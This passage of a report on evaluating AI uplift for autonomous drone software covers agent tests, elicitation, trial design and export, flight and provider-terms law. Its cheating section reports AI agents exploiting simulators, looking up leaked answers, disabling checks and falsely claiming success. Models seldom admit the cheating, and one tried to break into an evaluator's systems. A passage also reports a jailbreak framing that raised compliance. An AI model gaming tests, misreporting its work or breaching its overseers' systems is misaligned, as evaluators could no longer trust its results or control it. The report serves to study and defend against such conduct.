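In about three months, Claude's overall success rate rose from 20% to 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least some success on all four tasks. Holder thought Claude still mainly lacked the ability to work coherently for a long time, since the earlier Claude 4.5 models already knew most of the relevant ideas. On the estimation task, those earlier models often made one or two serious mistakes and never found them.

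Each model attempted the arrow task only once because the task was expensive to run. A single success is compatible with any true success rate above about 5%, so Opus 4.6's result shows that it can do the task but not how often. Holder acknowledges that the task was easier than real visual navigation, because the arrows were clear and he supplied a program that generated labeled training pictures.

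The short time limits also make the results uncertain. A model that needs nine minutes to solve a problem fails a test that ends after seven and a half, even though a builder would wait. Testers should record whether an agent ran out of time, ran out of attempts or submitted a program that didn't work.

### Learning speed and final quality

Anthropic's guidance score counts every launch, including the first ones, when the agent has barely started. If qᵢ is the chance that launch i succeeds, the expected score over n launches is

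development score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ÷ n

This average mixes how fast an agent learns with how good its program finally becomes. The following invented example shows how the two can point in opposite directions:

| | Flights 1–6 | Flights 7–12 | Development score | Score on held-out flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 50% | 95% |
| Agent B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 65% |

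Agent B has the higher development score, but almost anyone would rather have Agent A's program. Opus 5's score of 47% against a moving vehicle is similarly ambiguous, because its programs may have succeeded about half the time throughout, or failed on the first six launches and then succeeded about 95% of the time.

Anthropic chose this score so that a model does well only if it finds a good solution early. That makes sense if each flight stands for a real one that might destroy a drone. But for a builder who can crash a thousand times in a simulator at almost no cost, the quality of the final program matters more than how early the model finds it.

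Held-out flights, like those in Anthropic's navigation test, separate the two. Five flights per trial is few when simulated flights cost so little, and fifty would give a much better estimate of each program's performance. The tester should still report the development flights as a learning curve, because fast learning matters to someone who can afford only a few real flights.

The rules also have to specify which version of the program counts. An agent's last edit may break something that worked earlier, so the agent should be free to submit any version it has saved, as a human builder could.

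### Weak elicitation

A low score may reflect the test setup more than the model's ability. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same six tasks with three kinds of feedback. In every case, the agent could run its first program and up to ten revisions.

| Feedback after each attempt | Trials completed | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Program output and last camera image | 19 of 60 (32%) | 25 |
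| The same, plus a record of each step with pictures | 29 of 60 (48%) | 19 |
| Output and last image, plus a chance to inspect the result | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 |

With the third kind of feedback, the agent wrote a separate program that flew the drone back to look into the basket, or pushed a box to find out how it turned. These checks ran after the simulator had scored the attempt and couldn't earn points. They also didn't count toward the limit on revisions, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time in the simulator.

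Giving the agent more data did not reliably help. On a bottle-carrying task, Opus 5 succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with basic feedback and in all 10 when it could inspect the result. It never succeeded when it had full videos and logs but no set procedure for using them.

The software a model works through can matter just as much. On a cabinet-opening task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed all ten trials with basic feedback when the researchers connected to it directly, but succeeded in six of ten through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A tester who tried only the direct connection might have concluded that Astra couldn't do the task.

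Sometimes the tester's own tools cause the failure. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), models commanded drones instead of writing their software. Some of the tools appeared to report on the whole mission when they were tracking only the current leg, and the models acted on those reports. The researchers counted these failures separately from the models' own mistakes, corrected the server, and repeated the affected trials. Testers of coding agents should do the same so that they don't mistake a simulator bug for a limit on the model.

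A practical check is to increase the agent's resources until its score stops rising. Suppose its programs succeed on 45% of held-out flights after 12 development flights, 70% after 50 and 72% after 200. If the tester had stopped at 12, the result would have been 27 points too low. Going beyond 200 would probably add little, so the tester could try better feedback or a different coding tool next.

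### Leaked solutions and exploited simulators

Test results understate a model's ability if elicitation is poor and overstate it if the model cheats. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it. CAISI distinguishes between finding a leaked solution and gaming the scoring system. In its old test records, it found that some models had looked up published answers and others had disabled the checks their programs were supposed to pass.

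Agents succeeded by cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the test and the kind of cheating. These figures are lower bounds from coding and cybersecurity tests, so they are a poor guide to drone simulations. One fault in a simulator could affect far more than 5% of runs, because an agent that finds it can use it on every flight.

If a simulator checks for collisions only ten times a second, a fast drone could pass through a thin wall between two checks. An agent that noticed this would score well with a program that would crash a real drone. The simulator might also store a rover's true position in a file that the agent can read. Changing the starting position fixes neither problem, so ordinary held-out flights could miss both. Running the finished program in a second simulator, without access to the first one's files, would probably reveal them.

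CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leaked answers from the test environment, adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, and protecting the files used for scoring. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access. Anthropic also kept its drone agents offline. This prevents agents from looking up answers but doesn't protect against simulator faults.

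Rules can also be too strict. CAISI once told models not to look up information about a software vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download and inspect the program's source code. A drone test that bans open-source software has the same problem, because any real builder would use such software. One solution is to run an offline version to compare models and a second version, with a list of permitted websites, to estimate what a builder could get.

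Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model examined for cheating attempted it in some cybersecurity tests. When asked afterward, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems.

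AISI uses an AI monitor to search the records of each run and has people review the records behind its published capability results. For drones, a reviewer could start with flights that look too good, such as one in which the program finds a hidden rover before the camera could have seen it. If the reviewer finds an exploit, the best response is to repair the simulator and repeat the runs. Counting every affected run as a failure could understate the model's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it.

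### From agent scores to human uplift

Holder argues that if a model can complete his tasks alone a good part of the time, it can obviously help people who aren't experts. There is something to this. A person who simply lets the agent work should do about as well as the agent, so

uplift ≥ a − p₀

where a is the agent's success rate on the same task. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and people without it succeed 10% of the time, uplift should be at least 70 points. If people without it succeed 75% of the time, the formula guarantees only 5 points. An agent test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure p₀.

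A low agent score is even less informative. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time and people without it succeed 10% of the time, the lower bound on uplift is negative, yet the two together might succeed 50% of the time. This is one reason Anthropic calls its results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The company believes a human partner with web access and real-world tests could have corrected most of the weaker models' mistakes. If so, the gap between people using Kimi K3 and people using Opus 5 could be much smaller than the gap between the two models working alone.

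AI models wrote all of the roughly 10,000 lines of code in Burke's drone control station in 2025, but Burke supplied the goals, pasted in error messages, switched models when one repeatedly failed on the same task, and flew the tests. The first attempt stalled because the conversation became too long for the model. Later the code grew too large for the models to keep track of, and he had them split it into smaller files. An agent using those models without a person's help might well have stopped at either point.

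The twentyfold gain in speed is probably exaggerated. It rests on Burke's estimate that students had needed about 2,000 hours for a very similar system. He calculated those hours from course credits, not work records, and the students were still learning. Burke also knew from the earlier project what the new system had to do. The control station only shows the drone on a map and sends it commands such as takeoff or landing, so the project is weak evidence about software for recognizing objects or navigating without satellites.

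People can also get less out of an agent than the formula suggests, as the experienced developers who worked more slowly with AI show. A user may reject a correct program or insist on a bad plan. False claims of success are a particular problem for novices, who may believe the agent and stop, whereas an engineer will test the program anyway.

The larger gap in the inference is physical work, which agent tests leave out completely. As a rough approximation, suppose that getting the software right and getting the aircraft right are independent:

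chance of a working drone = chance of working software × chance of a working aircraft

If an agent raises the chance of working software from 20% to 80%, uplift on the software is 60 percentage points. But if only 10% of builders can assemble, wire and calibrate the aircraft, their chance of a working drone rises from 2% to 8%, an uplift of 6 points. If the model also helps with the wiring and raises that 10% to 30%, the chance of a working drone rises from 2% to 24%, an uplift of 22 points. The agent's simulator score would be the same in both cases.

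Lee and colleagues ran two of their AI-written programs on a real drone without changing them. One completed its task in four of five trials and the other in three of five. This suggests that such programs can work in real flight as well as in simulation, but the researchers had built the aircraft and supplied the flight controller and the software that planned collision-free movements. A novice would have to find or build all of these first.

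An uplift trial can narrow this gap with little extra work by also giving its tasks to agents, using the same simulator and scoring. If people with the model finish the tasks 45% of the time and the agent alone finishes 30%, the assessor has at least one measurement of what a person adds. If a later model raises the agent's score to 80%, the human result is clearly out of date. The assessor can't predict the new uplift from one measurement, but has good reason to run the trial again.

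## Legal and clearance limits on testing outside defense institutions

A civilian team can usually test drone software on a harmless task without a license from any defense agency. It may need a license if its sponsor wants a weapon or if foreign participants would learn how to work on a weapon. This section covers mostly US rules and notes the main differences in the EU and UK. It is general information as of early December 2026, not legal advice.

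### Export control

Two sets of US rules limit what a team may share with foreigners. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology, including ordinary drones. Even inside the United States, showing controlled information to a visiting foreign student can count as an export to the student's country, so the team should check its participant list as well as its equipment.

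ITAR matters when a project involves a defense article, an item on the Munitions List such as an armed drone. Technical data is the information needed to design, build, test or operate a defense article. It includes directly related software, so software written to steer a particular missile almost certainly qualifies. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) excludes information in the public domain and general principles of science, mathematics and engineering that universities commonly teach, so a lecture on estimating position from a camera is not technical data.

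Helping a foreign person design, build or use a defense article is a defense service, and training counts as help. Under the State Department's interpretation, a team can provide a defense service even if it teaches only from public textbooks. These rules depend on the object the software is for, so having teams' drones follow a toy car avoids most of the problem. The number of drones can also matter, because the Munitions List has included flight control systems that let drones fly as a swarm. Adding a second cooperating drone could therefore change the legal position more than adding a better camera.

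It is less settled whether answers from a model without its safeguards count as technical data. The definition depends on the information, regardless of its author, so an answer about modifying a munition might qualify when a foreign participant reads it. A sensible precaution is to monitor the conversations and stop any that turn to weapons.

Under the EAR, the drone itself may be on a control list. The US, EU and UK lists share an entry for civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's natural sight and stay up for at least an hour, or at least 30 minutes if they are designed to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. A small quadcopter with a 20-minute battery falls outside this entry, but a thermal camera for flights at dusk may have its own entry.

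An unlisted item can still require an export license because of how it will be used. BIS's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* applies when an exporter knows that an item will be used in certain rocket or drone projects. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older guide, these include drones with a range of at least 300 km for use in or by countries listed as missile-technology concerns. Few research quadcopters fly that far, but the rule also covers drones in those countries when the exporter can't determine their range or purpose. A team should therefore get advice before sending even rover-following code to a partner there.

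#### When research is exempt

Universities avoid many of these rules through an exemption for fundamental research. According to Oklahoma State University, the EAR defines this as research whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. ITAR has a similar exemption. According to FindLaw's *§ 22.120.11 Public domain*, a university loses the ITAR exemption if it accepts restrictions on publication or takes US government funding with specific controls on who may see the results.

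An AI company that lends a team an unfiltered model will probably want to read the paper before publication. The EAR allows the company to check that the paper doesn't reveal its confidential information or damage its patent rights. If the contract also lets the company block results it considers dangerous, the team may lose the exemption.

The exemption covers software that the researchers intend to publish, but a responsible team may not want to publish the best software its participants write. Any code the team plans to withhold needs its own legal check. This needn't stop the trial, because a program that follows a toy car may well fall under no specific entry on either list, and participants from most countries could then normally see it. But the team should get an expert's judgment before recruiting, while it can still change the task.

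The exemption also covers only results. According to the University of Mississippi, it doesn't extend to controlled equipment or to training foreign nationals on defense articles. A team that can publish everything could still need a license to send a controlled camera to a colleague abroad. Public information is generally exempt too, but sending it to an embargoed country may still require a license, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

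A team that can't tell which regulations apply can ask the State Department for a formal decision. BIS alone determines what the EAR cover, but its answer has no effect on ITAR (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), so asking only BIS isn't enough. Many guides cite old ITAR section numbers. Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120* places the current definitions of defense service, technical data and public domain in sections 120.32 to 120.34.

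#### The EU and the UK

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) controls civilian items that also have military uses, and it treats emailing controlled software to someone outside the EU as an export. Member states license weapons under their own laws. Unlike the US, the EU does not generally treat sharing information with a foreigner inside its borders as an export. A foreign doctoral student in Munich could therefore often work with controlled code that would require a license in Boston. But helping with weapons of mass destruction, or with military projects in embargoed countries, can require authorization even if the person receiving the help is only visiting the EU.

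The UK kept a similar system after leaving the EU. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme also requires researchers of many nationalities to get approval before starting work in certain sensitive subjects.

The research exemption is narrower in both places than in the US. It covers only basic scientific research, which aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal. An uplift trial meant to inform a company's release decision arguably has a practical goal, so planning to publish the results may not be enough to exempt a European team.

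### Flight and radio

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates outdoor airspace, so a team that flies inside a building avoids nearly all of its rules. The following choices matter most for outdoor flights.

| Design choice | US rule | Lawful alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a weapon | Illegal unless the FAA authorizes it | Photograph the target |
| Drop an object | Legal if it creates no undue hazard to people or property | Drop a beanbag over an empty field |
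| Fly beyond the pilot's sight | Requires special permission | Use a shorter course |
| Fly with nobody able to take control | Not allowed under the standard rules for small drones | Keep a safety pilot ready |
| Jam or fake satellite signals | Illegal for private parties | Withhold or alter the signal in software |

The rule on flying beyond the pilot's sight may soon change. The FAA published its Part 108 proposal on August 7, 2025, and a 2024 law gives it 16 months from that date to issue the final version. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* put the deadline at December 7, 2026, and reported that the rule was still under White House review in early December. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) explains that the rule would make such flights routine instead of requiring case-by-case exemptions. It would also require remote identification,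 detection and avoidance of other aircraft, and operator certification. A trial that needs only a few hundred meters of field would gain little by waiting for the rule.

Europe is stricter about autonomy itself. In the low-risk "open" category, the EU's aviation safety agency allows automatic drones, which follow a preset route, but not autonomous ones. A European team should therefore ask its national authority how it would classify a drone that chooses its own path while following a rover.

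#### Testing signal loss without a jammer

US law bans private parties from operating jammers, even on their own land, because the interference can reach aircraft and emergency services. Broadcasting a false satellite signal is also illegal without authorization. A team can simulate jamming without transmitting by withholding position data from the navigation software during flight, as in the outage test described earlier. To simulate false signals, it can change the position data before the software reads it, or feed a simulated signal into the receiver through a cable on a test bench.

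These substitutes test how the software responds to a missing or wrong position. They do not test the antenna, or whether jamming also cuts the video link, so a drone that passes could still fail under real interference.

Testing under real jamming requires a host with the authority to jam signals. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025) describes four days of trials on an Army range in Alaska, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's commercial technology office. The trials were meant to show whether small attack drones could find, hold and hit targets while others disrupted their navigation and radio links. Four companies or partnerships had contracts, but only two came to Alaska. Such trials can show how a product performs under jamming, but two participants can't provide the comparison groups that an uplift trial needs.

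### Ethics review and privacy

The people who write the software are research subjects, because the trial measures their performance. US universities normally require approval from an ethics board before recruitment starts. The board will look at consent, pay, the risk of propeller injuries and the handling of recorded conversations. Anyone the drone follows needs the same protection.

Under US rules, ethics boards weighing the risks of research with human subjects should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. So a board may approve a trial that is safe for its participants without considering whether the finished software could help an attacker. The team should have a separate group review the risk of misuse and give it authority to change the task or stop the trial.

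How privacy law applies depends mostly on whether the footage shows identifiable people. In the EU, such footage is personal data, and much stricter rules apply to identifying someone by their facial features. Illinois and some other US states also restrict the collection of face data. Andon Labs' Detect task, which gave models a reference photo of one person's face, would need more legal work than a task to find someone in an orange vest. Consent from the person in the photo doesn't cover passersby. Having the drone follow a rover on closed ground avoids almost all of these privacy issues.

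### Model providers' terms

A trial can be legal and still break the terms of the AI company whose model it tests. Anthropic announced new rules on October 8, 2026, effective November 12, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using Claude to develop or test weapons, including retrofitted hardware, or to write software for targeting, fire control or engagement. It also bans arming drones and tracking people without their consent.

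A program that follows a toy car or a consenting volunteer appears to be allowed, but the same program falls within the ban if the team describes it as a test of targeting software for an attack drone. The purpose matters more than the code, so the written plan should state the harmless task accurately. Describing a weapons project as a study of toy cars would be dishonest and would give no legal protection.

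Some less obvious choices can also cause trouble under these terms:

- **Getting around refusals.** Anthropic forbids bypassing its safeguards without prior authorization. In the tests by Vals AI described earlier, claiming that the exercise was a video game raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's compliance from 36% to 82% of responses, NDTV reports. A tester who wants to use such a trick should get permission first.
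- **Training a smaller model.** Users may not train an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization. A participant who has Claude label rover images and then trains a small vision program on them might break this rule.
- **Letting the model fly.** If a drone acts on Claude's output without human approval where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. It must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection fails, and a controller independent of Claude must enforce its speed and other limits.

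The requirements for flying don't apply to code that a qualified person reviews before it runs on the equipment. In a trial with novices, a staff member would have to do that review and could contaminate the result by explaining the bugs. The reviewer should approve or reject programs on safety grounds only, and follow the same procedure in every arm.

Researchers who need a model without filters must negotiate with the developer. Anthropic names programs where users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, but none for weapons or drones. It may also agree on different restrictions with certain government customers. Under the published policy, a university studying weapons or drones can only ask for individual permission, which gives the company some control over who studies its product.

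OpenAI's terms also ban weapons development, and NDTV reports that the company is working on changes to how its models handle drones and related software. A team could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers without needing the developer's permission for each test, though the model's license may contain restrictions. The result would apply to that model, but not necessarily to Claude or ChatGPT.

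### What clearance would add

Classified information could make tests of perception and navigation more realistic. For perception, it could provide images of real military vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes US Army software trained on imagery of relevant targets in a range of environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged ones. For navigation, military data could show how real jammers behave. Classified information would add much less to a test of integration, since a loose connector or a late camera image causes the same problems on a civilian drone as on a military one.

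A person can get a US security clearance only if a government agency or a cleared company sponsors them, and they must need the particular information for their work. An organization needs its own clearance to hold classified material. The UK also requires a sponsor. The military organization that runs a range separately decides who may come. Some events admit many outsiders. More than 100 companies took part in two days of NATO experiments in Latvia, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*.

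Requiring clearance would allow more realistic targets but make the builders less representative. Most people who could join a classified trial quickly are citizens who already work in defense, whereas the assessor may want to know what novices or small civilian teams can do. AI agents don't have this problem, so a government laboratory could run them on classified tasks if it can install the model on a secure network, while ordinary participants do the harmless version outside.

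#### What the government institutes do

The obvious US partner is CAISI, the NIST center that studied cheating by AI agents. The center has been renamed, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Drones are not among them, but the wording allows for other demonstrable risks.

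CAISI has access that a civilian team lacks. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government.

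Outside organizations can work with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under a joint research agreement. The government chose chemistry, and Scale's head of policy claims the company could easily repeat the process in any field. But a drone version would be harder, because questions are much easier to write than flight tests. The partnership was announced in February 2025 and produced its first benchmark in October 2026, so a team seeking a similar agreement should expect a long wait.

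DualChem is also a weaker example of how to measure uplift than its description suggests. Scale says it studied how much uplift a novice could get, but the main reported results are accuracy scores for about 30 models, the best of which scored roughly 67%. FedScoop doesn't describe any group of novices answering with and without a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also paid little public attention to drones, as its published work is mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which would be a natural partner for tests with military data.

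The Pentagon may have the closest official project to an uplift assessment. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that in early 2026 it asked companies for AI benchmarks covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. The requested system should test whether people and AI together do better than either alone. That includes a comparison with people working without AI, but the stated purpose is to help the government adopt AI, not to find out what an attacker could do with it.

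### Independence or realism?

A classified assessment can use better threat data, but outsiders can't check its tasks, comparison group or thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of an executive order that set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders can't catch mistakes.

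The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers don't pay them. They would be independent of the AI companies but not fully independent of the government, because several of them depend on the Pentagon for funding.

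Time is another limit. The order asks participating developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. If the same arrangement applied to drone assessments, a four-week trial would leave at most two days for scoring and analysis. Tests with agents could finish within the 30 days, but a study with people would have to start earlier or use a previous model.

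For most civilian teams, independence matters more than realism at the start. An open study on a harmless task could provide the first drone uplift figure that others can check. A cleared partner could then measure the gap between the harmless task and the real one, as described earlier. The two projects should have separate contracts and staff, because the university could lose its research exemption if a partner has the right to approve the open paper.

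### The same tracking study in two versions

Suppose a US university has 40 teams write software that makes a small drone follow a toy rover, and two of the participants are foreign students. In a second version of this example, a defense company pays for the study and wants to use the best software in an attack drone.

| | Open university project | Study with a stated military use |
|---|---|---|
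| Foreign participants | Can probably take part | May need a State Department license |
| Sponsor's control of the paper | Can protect its own confidential information | Must approve the results |
| Signal loss | Withheld in software | Real jamming on a military range |
| Ethics review | University board | University board, plus Pentagon review if the Pentagon funds it |
| Use of Claude | Allowed with normal filters | Banned without special terms from Anthropic |
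| Who can check the result | Any qualified researcher | People whom the sponsor allows |

The programs in both versions could be identical on the first day. A stated military use doesn't automatically turn general tracking software into a defense article. The legal position changes as the company directs the teams to adapt the software to its weapon, because their code may become technical data and teaching the two students may become a defense service. The company also can't rely on Anthropic's exception, which mentions government customers but not their contractors.

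A project can move from the first version to the second by accident. For example, a defense company might offer the university pictures of armored vehicles partway through the project, in exchange for the right to approve the paper. The team should refuse that condition, or stop and get legal advice before opening the files. If the company still wants the research, it can run its own study after the university publishes, with its own staff and licenses.

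## Putting the assessment together and reporting it

The following study and its results are invented. A university wants to know how much a new frontier model helps programmers without robotics experience write autonomy software. It recruits 126 of them, uses a screening test to sort them into 42 sets of three people with similar skills, and randomly assigns one person from each set to each of three arms. All three arms have web search and free software. The first has nothing else, the second also has an older open-weight model, and the third also has the frontier model with its filters switched off. Everyone works alone for four weeks.

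The task is to make a small drone follow a toy rover past obstacles, without satellite positioning, and then land on a flat trailer behind the rover. Staff supply the drone, its autopilot and a starter program that takes off, hovers and lands, so everyone has something to submit. Staff score the landing with an adapted version of a public NIST score sheet, which counts accurate landings within a time limit. Under its rules, a trial ends if the drone hits the equipment, the ground or the safety enclosure.

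All 126 programs fly a simulated course that no participant has seen. A participant passes if their program completes at least 8 of 10 runs. The main comparison is between the frontier model and free tools. Staff then draw 20 submissions from each arm at random and fly each one 10 times in a netted hall. At 12 flights an hour, these 600 flights take 50 hours, or about two working weeks at five hours a day.

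Repeated flights of one program give less information than independent flights. If 60% of the programs succeed on five flights in six and the rest never succeed, the 200 flights in each arm give as much information as about 29 independent ones. The flight results will then be uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

In a separate agent-only test, each of the two models attempts the same task 100 times without a person, using the same simulator, starter program and pass mark. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores of people alone, AI alone and people with AI, with confidence intervals. The university can do this for both models. If the frontier model passes 75% of the time alone and people using it pass only 60%, some participants are getting less help from the model than it could provide.

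### The order of work

The university works through seven steps. Each step has a failure the staff can look for and a rule they agree on before they begin.

| Step | Failure that would show here | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | The sponsor and its critics can't agree on what result would change the decision | Don't start the study |
| 2. Legal review | The sponsor wants to approve the paper, or the task needs a license | Change the contract or the task before recruiting |
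| 3. Pilot study | Of ten people without AI, none finish or more than six do | Change the task and try it on ten new people |
| 4. Registration | Two analysts apply the plan to the same made-up data and reach different verdicts | Rewrite the plan before anyone gets the model |
| 5. Trial | A participant asks for help with a weapon, or the developer changes the model | Suspend that person's access; end the trial in every arm if the developer can't restore the model within two days |
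| 6. Held-out flights | A reference program does much worse than it did in rehearsal, or a drone injures someone | Stop flying until staff have fixed the cause |
| 7. Analysis | Two analysts get different figures from the same data | Publish nothing until they find the error |

A privately funded team in the United States may not need an ethics board's approval, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends seeking formal review anyway, because review helps establish that such research is legitimate. That study was a pilot to test whether researchers could measure uplift in a laboratory. It concluded that they could, but that estimating its size would take more participants. The drone pilot has a similarly limited purpose, so the university should use it to fix the task, not to publish an uplift figure. Its ten participants can't join the main trial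 because they have already practiced.

The university should also run the agent a few times during the pilot. If the frontier model completes the task alone on nearly every attempt, the task is too easy to show improvement in later models.

Registration means depositing the plan, with a date, where the university can't quietly change it. The plan names the main outcome, the thresholds and the method of analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that registration gives weak protection if researchers leave out some registered outcomes. It also proposes a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about what AI causes. If the true pass rates were 60% and 30%, a trial with 42 people per arm would meet that standard only about half the time. The university therefore states in its plan that it will call a result with a p-value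 between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive".

None of the stopping rules depends on which arm is ahead, and the staff don't compare the arms until the trial is over. Someone outside the research team should decide when a safety rule applies, because the researchers will want to finish. If the trial ends early, the university should publish the reason and the results up to that day. Otherwise, a developer could end the trial and keep embarrassing results unpublished by updating its model in the third week.

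### Reading four possible results

Each row below compares the frontier model with free tools and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The flight intervals assume that flights of the same program are as similar to each other as in the example above.

| Result | Pass in simulation | Success in flight | What the university can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in simulation only | 60% against 29%: 31 points (11 to 51) | 22% against 20%: 2 points (−19 to 23) | The model helps such programmers pass this simulated course |
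| Gain in simulation and flight | 60% against 29%: 31 points (11 to 51) | 50% against 20%: 30 points (7 to 53) | The model also helps them write software that works on this real drone |
| Faster work, no better reliability | 45% against 43%: 2 points (−19 to 24), but 6 days sooner (3 to 9) | 36% against 35%: 1 point (−24 to 26) | The model saves time, with no sign of a new ability |
| No difference, wide interval | 36% against 31%: 5 points (−15 to 25) | 28% against 25%: 3 points (−20 to 26) | Very little, except that a very large gain is unlikely |

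A gain found only in simulation is easy to misreport. The university did not find a gain in flight, but it has not ruled one out, because the flight result is compatible with an uplift of 23 points. The university may be able to use the flight logs to explain why the simulation and flight results differ. If most programs written with the model crash because they relied on the simulator's perfect images, the participants who used the model tuned their software to the simulator. If programs from both arms crash because the landing gear catches on the trailer, conditions on the real course are obscuring any difference between the arms.

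A gain in both simulation and flight is the strongest of the four results, but it applies only to software. Staff built and calibrated the drones, so the university can't claim that the model helps a programmer produce a working drone from parts. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Under the example thresholds of 10 and 30 points set earlier, the simulation result rules out "none" but is consistent with either small or large uplift. The flight result doesn't rule out "none" because its interval starts at 7, below the 10-point threshold.

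*Faster work without better reliability* matters if the builders in the threat scenario have little time or money. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomized study in which five participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. AI agents helped them finish sooner and recover when they got stuck, but the researchers had no verified correct results to compare with, so they couldn't judge whether the faster work was right. The drone study can measure correctness because every program has to fly a course its author has never seen. In both studies, however, participants know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they work.

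The accurate summary of the drone result is "we found a difference of 5 points, and the data are compatible with anything from −15 to 25". Readers often take a result like this to mean that the model is safe. Gupta and colleagues list several earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under headings such as "no significant uplift". One compared 15 groups of participants, and another divided 30 experts among three arms. Trials that small could easily miss a large effect.

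The comparison with the older model needs its own interval in every case, and with 42 people per arm it will usually be inconclusive.

### What the report has to state

The best-developed checklist for reports on dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its creators consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets in full and half a point for each it meets in part. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details published somewhere else. Version 1 covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and its creators warn that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. Most of the criteria carry over to drones quite easily, though. A drone report should state:

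- which builder it is concerned with, and how the harmless task differs from the dangerous one
- which results would have counted as large, small or no uplift, and whether the team chose those thresholds before the trial
- one complete example of a run, and whether it was typical
- the exact model versions, the filters in force, the number of refusals, and the tools and time each agent had
- how the team recruited participants, what the comparison group could use, and how many people broke the rules
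- every registered outcome with its interval, and both the average and the best result for agents
- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone on the team disagreed with it

The standard also covers how long decision-makers had to study the results before the model's release. Even a careful trial is of little use to them if they receive the results the evening before.

Another criterion is that the report should predict near-term performance. The agent-only test makes this practical for drones. The university could write that it expects the next frontier model to pass at least 90% of its attempts alone, and that it will treat the human results as out of date if a model does so. Readers would then know when to stop relying on the 31 points.

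*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades only the reporting, so a report can satisfy all 28 of its criteria and still describe a bad test. It also has no criteria for random assignment or dropout. Medicine has long-established checklists that cover these, SPIRIT for trial plans and CONSORT for results, and both have versions for trials of AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that those versions assume a medical treatment that stays the same throughout the trial. A team running a drone assessment would therefore have to add a record of every change to the model or its tools.

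The same guidelines offer a template for the main claim. Filled in for the second result in the table, it would read:

Over four weeks, access to the frontier model raised the share of programmers without robotics experience who passed an unseen simulated follow-and-land course by an estimated 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 51), compared with web search and free software. Applying this estimate to other people, other drones or real targets requires more evidence.

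A summary such as "AI doubles the success rate of drone builders" would be wrong in several ways. Ratios need particular care because a fourfold gain could be a rise from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%, and only the second would change what most novices can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* sensibly calls for the separate scores as well as the ratio.

By these criteria, the published account of Anthropic's drone simulations reports its method well. It gives the number of launches, the scoring rules and the feedback each model received, and it states that everything took place in simulation. However, it sets no score that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and it includes no human results on the drone tasks. An outsider can therefore compare the models but can't judge how much concern the best one warrants.

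### What to publish and what to withhold

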